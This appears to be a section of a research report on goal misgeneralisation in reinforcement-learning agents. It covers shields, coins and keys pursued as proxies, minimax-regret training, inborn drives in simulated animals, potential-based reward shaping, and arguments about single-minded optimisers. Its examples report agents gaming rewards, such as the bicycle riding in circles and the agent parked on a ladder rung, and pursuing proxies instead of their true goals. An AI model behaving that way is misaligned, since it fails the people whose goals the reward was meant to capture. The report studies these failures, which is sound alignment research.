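In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agent gains reward by collecting apples and loses it when monsters attack. It can also collect shields, which give no reward. When a monster attacks an agent that has a shield, the attack destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

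Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and compared their behaviour over long episodes. All the agents sensibly began by collecting mainly shields. As the number of monsters fell, the agents trained on 100 or 200 steps switched mainly to apples, but the agent trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

Some monsters nearly always remain in a 25-step episode, so shields are nearly always useful. An agent that seeks shields only when monsters threaten it behaves almost the same as one that always seeks them. The difference appears only after the agent has survived longer than it ever did in training.

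This comes close to the removal test, in which the means stops serving any purpose. The agent can see the whole grid, including whether any monsters remain, so it doesn't have to infer a hidden change in the rules. The test also introduces no new objects or layouts. The agent reaches the unfamiliar situation by playing well, because its own shields destroy the monsters. Something similar could happen in Craftax if an agent whose training episodes ended in early death became good enough to survive long after making every tool.

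Collecting shields is also more clearly wasteful than collecting spare keys, because the agent misses apples it could have picked up in the same time. But simply lengthening the training episodes fixed the problem, because the agent then experienced a world with few monsters and learned to change its priorities.

### Which proxy the network learns

Some other games show how inductive biases determine what an agent learns to pursue, although the proxies in these games, unlike keys and shields, are not means to the goal. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues also report a replication of this result.

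The coin still had some effect on the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the real agents missed it less often. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further.

The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. The critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Its values were highest when the agent was touching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate fell. A researcher who relied on the critic to infer the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

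In the first of two maze tasks, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner kept going there after the cheese was moved, as in the earlier example. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Agents can therefore keep relying on a proxy even when it is sometimes wrong during training.

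The other maze task had no favoured location. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The reward gave no information about whether colour or shape mattered. Colour is evidently easier for this kind of network to use.

### How often the proxy has to fail

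The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how many exceptions training needs. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *proxy-distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal, as in a maze full of spare keys. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so no amount of training there can discourage pursuing the proxy.

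Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share after deployment. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and that training stops somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short at the true goal by more than $C$. The theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that

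- comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in training, and
- pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, falling short of the best true reward by more than $\beta C$.

The proof considers a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these are a share $\alpha$ of training levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 1% of the best average, the policy meets the stopping condition. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after deployment and $C$ is 0.5, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

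A similar estimate works for wood in Craftax. Suppose that in one episode out of a thousand, an agent reaches the point where wood is useless. Even if it earned nothing in those episodes, its average loss would be at most 0.1% of the maximum score. Chopping a few unnecessary trees would lower the score by far less, so imperfect training could easily leave the agent with a drive to collect wood.

But the theorem only proves that a policy of this kind exists among those that training might accept. It makes no assumptions about inductive biases, so we can't infer from it how likely a network is to learn such a policy.

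### Training on the worst cases

The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent actually gets. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward. Suppose the best route through a maze opens three chests at steps 11, 21 and 31, and the discount factor is 0.99. The total is $0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30}$, or about 2.46. An agent that first spends 30 steps on spare keys opens the same three chests at steps 41, 51 and 61 and gets about 1.82. Its regret is 0.64, although it opened every chest.

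*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. If the agent has learned to collect keys for their own sake, the adversary can give it mazes full of spare keys until it stops doing so.

The second theorem proves that this works under ideal conditions. If the agent can see which level it is in, it can do the best thing in each one, so some policy has no regret anywhere. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax solution therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. An agent that comes within 1% of the best average can still fail completely in one level out of a hundred, which a 1% limit on worst-case regret rules out.

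The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and the reward must be correct in all of them. It also weakens if the adversary isn't perfect or the agent can't see the whole level. Minimising regret is different from maximising the worst score. An adversary seeking low scores can choose levels in which nobody could do well, and the agent learns little from those.

Real training only approximates this. The simpler method in the paper, a form of prioritised level replay, generates levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest regret. The agent trains on the stored levels while the program updates its regret estimates. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret.

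Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward. The practical estimator subtracts the agent's current average reward from the highest reward it has achieved in that level. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best possible reward exactly, which in the keys game meant checking 21,600 orders for collecting keys and opening chests in each level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods on three maze games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In each game, they varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The table gives their main results.

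| Game | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% | Worked at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked with exact regret but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

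ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination, and it was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. When the mix contained none, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits created some. An adversary that can only replay levels from the mix cannot create them.

The failure in the keys game is the most relevant result here. The practical estimator detects poor play only if the agent has done better in the same level before. With 3 chests and 10 keys, an agent that learned in mazes full of chests rarely gets a high reward by luck. Its best result stays low, so its estimated regret is small and the adversary doesn't select these levels more often than they appear in the ordinary mix. A preference for keys may make this worse, because an agent that always collects keys first is unlikely to discover how quickly it could have opened the chests. Calculating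 regret exactly avoids the problem, but isn't practical for a game as large as Craftax.

### Skill, habit or want

An agent that collects useless keys might be bad at working out how many it needs. That seems to be part of the problem, since the agent apparently mistook the keys pictured in its inventory for objects in the maze. But bad perception doesn't explain why it went after those keys when there were chests to open.

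Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide better evidence that a general lack of skill does not explain the failures. Their agents see where all the walls, keys and chests are, and how many keys they are holding. Agents with the same kind of network did well in mazes with surplus keys if they had trained on enough such mazes. The agents that did badly in these mazes still scored highly on the proxy, which counts keys. So they could find their way around and collect things, and their mistakes were mostly in what they collected.

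Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal way to distinguish the wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares how well two explanations fit an agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the second is that it is a *device* that follows a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. They tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that imitated a memorised route, and broke down when the starting point moved, had a probability of only 0.07. The method gives sensible answers in these simple cases, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so what the keys agents were doing remains unsettled.

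Alternatively, collecting surplus keys may be a habit that persists because it barely reduces reward. This is at least partly true in the original keys game, where a 30-step detour reduced the reward from later chests by about 3%. The explanation is harder to apply to the shields, because the agent took them instead of apples.

A small loss of reward also explains how a drive could survive training, so it isn't evidence against a drive. If wanting something means steering towards it across a range of situations, the agents in the keys experiment do want keys, because they don't just repeat a fixed sequence of movements but find keys in mazes they have never seen. But the same behaviour could come from a planner with the wrong goal or from a simple rule such as "move towards the nearest key". Neither the keys experiment nor the shields experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

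It would help to know how far the agents would go out of their way. If a keys agent passed up a nearby chest for a useless key 50 steps away, a mild habit would be a poor explanation. We can't learn this from average reward, because a few long detours could reduce it as much as many short ones.

### Whether more variety removes the problem

The results give this objection a good deal of support. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels made a large difference, and longer episodes fixed the preference for shields. In the keys game, ordinary training succeeded once about 10% of mazes had more keys than chests. In each case, it seems that training could remove the agent's preference for the means.

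Varying the training levels helps only if the variation separates the means from the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 different levels, from a set of games designed to teach robust skills, and the agents still learned the wrong goals. The levels varied in their walls, obstacles and layout, but in one game the coin was always on the right, and in another there was never a spare key. More levels of the same kind would have made the agents better at getting around but no more likely to learn the right goal.

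Designers therefore need to know which connection to break, or have a search method that finds it. This is manageable when a game has one key and one chest. Craftax has many materials and tools, and an agent could come to value each for its own sake. Ordinary play breaks some of the connections but probably leaves others almost intact. For example, food stays useful as long as the character can starve.

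Longer training on the same mix is a weaker remedy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for substantially longer in the dish game, ordinary training became only slightly more robust. More training can bring a policy closer to the highest average reward, but if the exceptions are rare, handling them correctly adds little to that average.

An agent that keeps learning after deployment could, in principle, correct its own mistakes. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a game called Tree Gridworld that tests this. The agent never stops learning, and it gets reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. It learned to chop as fast as it could and wiped the trees out, although it would have earned more by leaving some standing. The trees eventually returned and the agent recovered. If extinct trees never grew back, which would take only a small change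 to the rules, the agent could not recover by continuing to learn.

### From small games to larger systems

The networks in these games are small by current standards. A training run in Langosco and colleagues' experiments took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and the agents had no memory of earlier steps. A larger network might learn the true goal from fewer exceptions, or learn unaided that the spare keys open nothing.

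Greater ability may not solve the problem either. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with learned models of how the world works and what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world makes its plans more competent, but if its model of what is rewarding is wrong, the improvement only helps it pursue the wrong thing. For example, a key-collecting agent that understood mazes better might just take a shorter route to the useless keys.

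Large networks can show this behaviour too. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, with examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before answering. It then asked needless questions in problems that had no unknowns. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* explains that the experiment tested whether a model would learn to value gathering information for its own sake, and that it worked immediately. The result is only loosely connected to reward, though, because Gopher picked up the pattern from its prompt and reward did not change its weights. It may have been copying the format of the examples.

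Another difficulty is that researchers deliberately looked for these results. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that Monster Gridworld needed quite a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version, the agent moved almost at random and never learned to plan a path. Other ideas failed altogether. The researchers thought that a model trained to summarise news might learn to value stating facts, and so would invent some when summarising an essay that had none. The model sometimes did invent facts, but its behaviour looked more odd than purposeful.

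The published examples therefore show that training can produce attachments to means, but they give very little evidence of how often it does. Not all of them were designed to show goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe an agent from an earlier project that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and lost reward. Following had been a means to finding the right order, and the agent kept doing it when it no longer worked.

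In the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one participant concluded that a network can keep a surprising amount of skill while pursuing the wrong goal, but only in unusual circumstances. Another agreed about present systems but not about future ones, which they expected to be more general and more competent. When its surroundings change, an agent with few skills usually just fails, while one whose skills carry over to many new settings has more opportunities to apply them to the wrong goal.

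## When a limited agent does better by wanting the means

In the keys and shields games, wanting the means lowered the agents' scores, and the preference survived because the loss seldom showed up in training. But an agent that plans poorly or has little time to learn may achieve more of its goal if it also wants the means to it.

### Separating fitness from reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied this with simulated animals. They separated two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. *Fitness* measures how well an animal did over its whole life, for instance how much it ate. The *internal reward* is the number the animal learns from while it lives. In place of evolution, a computer search tries many internal rewards and keeps the one that leads to the highest fitness.

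Finding that reward is the *optimal reward problem*. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same work, define the solution as

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right]$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn at random from some range, $h$ is the history of an animal that learns from the reward $r$ in that environment, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The candidates include rewards that simply copy fitness, so the winner can never do worse than a copy. The experiments ask whether anything does better, and what it rewards.

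Unlike the learned values described earlier, which fade when the thing they predict stops coming, an internal reward stays the same for the animal's whole life. If it favours water, the animal has an inborn drive for water, which the search selected because that drive raised fitness in earlier trials.

### Thirst

In the hungry-thirsty game, food lies in one corner of a 6-by-6 grid and water in another. The corners differ from one life to the next but stay fixed within a life. Eating ends hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking does not add to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

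Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The animals lived for 75,000 steps and used Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value for each action in each situation. The winning reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for only hungry, 1 for only thirsty and 0.5 for neither. The animals were almost always hungry, so the 0.04 gap between the first two values mattered most, and it worked as a penalty for thirst.

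Every reward that did better than the best reward copying fitness penalised thirst, and the penalty had to fall within a narrow range. Under some rewards, the animals spent far more time free of thirst than under the best reward, but they drank so often that they ate too little.

An animal rewarded only for eating is slow to learn that water is useful, because value has to spread back to the water from food on the other side of the grid. If it is also penalised for thirst, it gets feedback as soon as it drinks. It still has to learn where the water is, because its location changes between lives and so can't be built into the reward.

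The negative rewards also made the animals explore more. Their value estimates started close to 0, so when hunger was penalised, actions they had tried looked worse than actions they had not. A reward that copied fitness and gave 0 for hunger did very poorly, presumably because it did not encourage this exploration. The better copies penalised hunger, but they still did worse than rewards that also penalised thirst.

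### Boxes without food

The boxes game uses the same grid, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food. When the animal opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the animal must eat then or the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards under two conditions. In one, the animals lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table gives the winning rewards.

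| Situation | Food throughout | Food in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

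Both winning reward functions give a higher reward when a box is half-open, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. When food is available throughout, opening a box earns a positive reward. In the other condition it only reduces a penalty, but this was enough to keep the animals running between the boxes for the 10,000 steps without food. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it and began eating at close to their full rate. Animals whose reward matched fitness still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

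Animals with the winning reward went back and forth and ate from both boxes, while those with the fitness copy mostly waited at one box for it to close. Going back and forth was better because the researchers had set the closing probability so that a box took 10 steps to close on average, usually longer than the walk between boxes. As with thirst, keeping the boxes open more was not always better, since with some rewards both boxes were open even more of the time but the animals ate less.

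An animal that opens empty boxes for half its life seems to have a drive to open boxes, because it seeks this means of getting food even while it finds none. The drive is useful only because food arrives later, and the search could favour it only because this happened in every life.

### The advantage comes from the agent's limits

Singh and colleagues point out that an animal whose reward simply copied fitness would eventually reach the highest fitness, given enough time, an unchanging world and a suitable learning method. Their animals did not live long enough for this. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the general claim that a reward that differs from the true goal can make up for an agent's limits. They replaced evolution with a designer, who has a goal and may give the agent a different one.

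Their first test varied how far an agent could plan. A simulated bird moves on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but may need to plan up to 8 steps ahead to reach it. If it plans only 3 steps ahead and the worm is further away, every action looks equally good and it moves at random.

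The alternative reward adds a liking for actions the bird has not taken recently:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since it last took action $a$ in situation $s$, and the search sets the two weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$. The second term is 0 if the bird took the action one step ago and 0.99 if it took it 100 steps ago. This leads the bird to explore the grid systematically.

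The added reward made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, since it acted randomly whatever its reward. It also made no difference at a planning depth of 8 or more, because the bird could always foresee the meal. At depths in between, it helped a great deal. In some cases a bird with the added reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further without it.

The second test limited what the agent could perceive and remember. This bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had already looked. Its average results were as follows.

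| Bird | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Moving at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 745 |
| Able to track where the worm might be | 1,153 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model predicted food where it had eaten before, while the next worm always appeared somewhere else. The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently and only 0.147 to eating. This drive served as a substitute for memory, but a bird that could keep track of possible worm locations ate about 50% more worms.

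Agents with different limits benefited from different drives. In one world, the bird could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving by the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward made the bird avoid places where its predictions were often wrong, so it took the longer way round and ate about six times as much. The same reward also worked well in a different world, where a fan blew the bird back, so a drive suited to an agent's weakness can be useful in more than one environment.

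Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. The planning test supports this, but they do not prove it in general. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument that Samuelson and Swinkels made in 2006 about human desires. If people fully understood how the world works, they would reproduce more successfully by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible than by also valuing food and sex. People without that understanding do better by also valuing the intermediate steps.

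All this work relies on small worlds in which a program can try thousands of rewards. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) offered a faster method that gradually adjusts the internal reward during the agent's life. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) simulated creatures that inherit their rewards from their mothers and pass on a version modified by their own experience. The creatures get no fitness score, and those that behave badly die out. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards had encouraged. Drives can thus be corrected if the rewards keep changing, but in a standard Craftax run the rewards are fixed.

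### A bonus that pays for going in circles

Designers often add hand-designed rewards for useful steps to speed up learning, a practice known as *reward shaping*, but this can go badly wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

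The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, and that the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the agent picks up a tool. If the agent can drop the tool and pick it up again every two steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bonuses are worth

$$0.1\left(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. Any bonus above about 0.02 has the same effect. The threshold is lower for agents that discount future reward less, falling to about 0.002 with $\gamma$ at 0.999. Craftax avoids this particular loop because it rewards each achievement only once.

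Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that is always safe. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the situation, called a *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By their theorem, every policy that was best before the change is still best after it, and the change creates no new best policies.

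In the tool example, let $\Phi$ be 0.1 while the agent holds the tool and 0 otherwise. Picking it up now gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. Dropping it one step later gives a penalty of 0.1, which is discounted to 0.099, so the loop yields no net reward. The agent also gains nothing by holding the tool indefinitely, because each further step gives a penalty of 0.001, and the discounted penalties add up to 0.099.

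The general proof follows the same pattern. Over a whole sequence of steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds if the potential is bounded and is set to 0 once the episode ends. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting situation, which is the same for every policy. The bonus therefore changes when the agent receives feedback but not which policy is best.

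Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying by a positive constant can lead to a worse policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates this as a result about additions to the reward, where only potential-based ones preserve the best policies whatever the rules of the environment.

Klassen notes that a good potential estimates the best achievable value of each situation. If the estimate is perfect, the best achievable value under the new reward is 0 everywhere, which makes learning easy. So a bonus can contain everything about which means lead to the goal without doing harm, as long as the agent earns it for changes in value and not for being in a valuable situation.

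The same point applies to ordinary training, because the TD error $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ is the reward plus a safe bonus whose potential is the critic's estimate. If the training method credits each action with the discounted sum of all later errors, the critic's estimates of later states cancel, so a critic that overvalues wood gives the actor no incentive to collect wood in a loop. If the method uses only the next error or two, the estimates don't fully cancel, and a wrong one can mislead the actor until the critic corrects it.

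Safe bonuses cannot do everything the inborn drives did. Singh and colleagues point out that a potential has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, which learning eventually overwrites. A safe bonus for opening boxes might have worn off before any food appeared. The foraging bird needed to keep exploring for its whole life, but the best policy under its faulty model was to stay put, and a safe bonus would not have changed that. So the drives that help a limited agent most are also the ones that Ng and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

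### How little confusion is enough

In the earlier example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent stayed forever in a useful state that cost it 1 per step because a mistaken reward paid it to be there. They measure such mistakes by how far the reward has shifted towards value. The agent optimises a mixture

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the *degree of conflation*, between 0 and 1. Rescaling $\hat r$ or adding a constant makes no difference.

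Suppose again that the goal is worth 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. The instrumental state has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than the waiting state's. If a share $\beta$ of value is mixed into the reward, the instrumental state's apparent reward is about $-1 + 98\beta$. A full round trip earns roughly 1 per step with or without this mixing, so the agent prefers to stay in the instrumental state once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02. A reward that is 98% correct therefore produces the worst possible behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

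The theorem covers only this three-state world, but they expect similar trouble wherever two conditions hold:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states are valuable and easy to revisit, but their own reward is well below average.

Craftax seems to meet both conditions, because its achievements are one-off and an agent can go on gathering wood for no reward. But its episodes end and its inventory is limited, so an agent that wants to carry more wood would eventually have to stop.

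Marklund and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To finish the level, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. Finishing ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stand on the top rung repeatedly. Its reward function, which was learned from people, gave credit for situations where a reward was likely to follow. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

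This kind of error arises because people who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed, whereas the usual method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and there is enough data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The learned reward then completely conflates reward with value, and it doesn't use the differences in value between successive states that would have made it safe.

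The mistake here was in the reward, which the agent earned plenty of. An agent trained on the real game score would score nothing while it stood on the top rung, so training would tend to weaken any preference for standing there.

### Whether ordinary training chooses drives

An agent trained in Craftax has a fixed reward, and no outer search selects its drives. The optimal reward results could still apply if we treat the training reward as fitness, an episode as a life, and the network's weights as what the search adjusts. If the network plans within each episode but can look only a few steps ahead, weights that make it value wood may earn more reward than weights that make it value only unfinished achievements. Gradient descent would then actively favour the drive for wood.

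This claim is stronger than the one the keys and shields games support, and there are reasons to doubt it. In the experiments, the search could change only the reward, and each animal had to learn everything else from scratch. Gradient descent can change the whole policy. After a billion training steps, a Craftax agent has already learned to use wood to make tools, so it doesn't have to discover this in every episode. Thirst and box-opening were worth rewarding because the animals had little time to learn, and that constraint is largely gone for the Craftax agent.

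Training can work around an agent's remaining limits on planning and memory without giving it a general liking for wood. The agent could instead learn a rule such as "if the next tool needs wood and there is none in the inventory, go to the nearest tree", which scores just as well without making it collect surplus wood. A drive is better than such a rule only if it is easier for the network to learn or works in more situations. A drive to explore is perhaps the best candidate, since every Craftax world is new and an agent that can see only part of the map nearly always gains from seeing more.

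The experiments also suggest that any drive training favours would have its own limits. The best penalty for thirst disappeared once the animal had drunk, and penalties outside a narrow range led to worse results than no penalty. An agent with drives tuned this closely might behave almost like a single-minded optimiser in familiar worlds. Its drives would become noticeable in worlds where the tuning no longer fitted, for example if the boxes stayed empty for good.

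### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is the best-known case of a process that selects for one thing and produces agents that want others. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes, but animals seek food, warmth, sex and play. Evolutionary psychologists often say that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. For example, people use contraception when they want sex but not children.

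There is good evidence that some of these desires are inborn and not just learned from their results. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through learning. Singh and colleagues review evidence against this. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. The chance to explore also stays attractive without any further link to food, whereas rewards learned through food lose their appeal once the link ends.

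Animals evolved to want the means to their goals, but this is limited evidence that trained networks will too, because evolution shapes behaviour less directly than gradient descent does. Genes build a brain with certain rewards and a way of learning, but they cannot specify in detail what the adult will know or want. Inborn rewards for intermediate things are one of the few ways genes can steer behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, so it can shape behaviour with less reliance on such rewards.

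This suggests that training resembles learning within one life more closely than it resembles selection among agents. In this comparison, the reward a designer writes corresponds to the brain's inborn rewards, and the network's goals correspond to what a person comes to want through experience. Byrnes's account of desire, in which a demon edits what the agent wants, describes this kind of learning. People acquire lasting wants this way, and some of these are wants for means, such as a miser's love of money. So a trained network could still develop drives, but the explanation would be how credit is assigned within one agent, rather than selection.

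Training also gives more feedback than natural selection, which acts on little more than how many offspring an organism leaves. A training run can correct an agent after every short stretch of play, so gradient descent should be able to remove wasteful habits that selection would leave in place, at least where those habits reduce reward in situations that come up often in training.

Fitness is also an unusually hard goal to instil. No animal could perceive it, and until recently no human had the concept, so natural selection could only produce desires for its visible correlates. A diamond in Craftax, by contrast, appears on the screen, so a network can learn to seek it as easily as it can learn to seek wood. People's indifference to fitness is therefore weak evidence about agents trained on goals they can perceive.

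Evolution is therefore weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce. The results of Sorg and colleagues are more useful here because they apply to any process that keeps the highest-scoring agents from a set of limited ones, whether or not it involves genes. They also lead to a testable prediction. If ordinary training favours drives for the same reason, agents with a middling ability to plan or remember should make longer detours for useless wood than agents with less or more of that ability.

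## What varied tasks select for

The drives for keys and shields survived because they seldom reduced reward during training, and a different mix of training levels removed them. Training on more varied tasks might remove other drives in the same way, perhaps until only the pursuit of the rewarded goal was left. It is less clear that this would happen to drives for things like knowledge and resources, because they help with nearly every task and wanting them might seldom reduce reward even in more varied training.

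### The case for a single-minded optimiser

An online essay, *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, argues that varied training pushes agents towards single-minded optimisation. A *wrapper-mind* is a general-purpose problem-solver attached to a fixed goal. The essay answers critics of this picture of advanced AI, who include nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. Its argument has four premises:

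1. Training changes an agent when it scores worse than it could, and changes it less and less as it improves.
2. Any fixed set of drives or rules of thumb serves the rewarded goal in some environments and fails in at least one other.
3. An agent that trains in sufficiently varied environments will meet the ones where its drives fail.
4. In some environments resources are so scarce, or success so unlikely, that spending anything on another goal leads to failure.

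The author concludes that training moves the agent towards explicitly representing the rewarded goal and pursuing nothing else. They clarify in the comments that by "the rewarded goal" they mean something natural that the rewards point towards, such as finding cheese or winning a race, so the argument doesn't imply that the agent will seek the score itself.

Scarcity matters because many drives reduce an agent's reward only when time is short. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to reach an exit, and collecting wood on the way takes 20 extra steps. The agent can collect the wood and still get out in time if the exit is 60 steps away, but not if it is 90 steps away.

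The essay draws a second consequence from scarcity. An agent that passes up useful resources will sometimes run short later, so training should make agents take useful resources whenever they can. When the future is uncertain, such an agent would be hard to tell apart from one that simply likes having resources.

The author doesn't expect real training to produce clean wrapper-minds. Rules of thumb often work as well as explicit planning and are much faster, and some systems, such as calculators, need no goals. The author thinks training pushes towards wrapper-minds but can stop halfway, as it may have done with humans.

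### Whether the argument is circular

The most persistent critic in the comments distinguishes how an agent makes decisions from what it aims at, much as this report distinguishes organisation from aim. Varied tasks might teach an agent to plan well without determining what it plans for.

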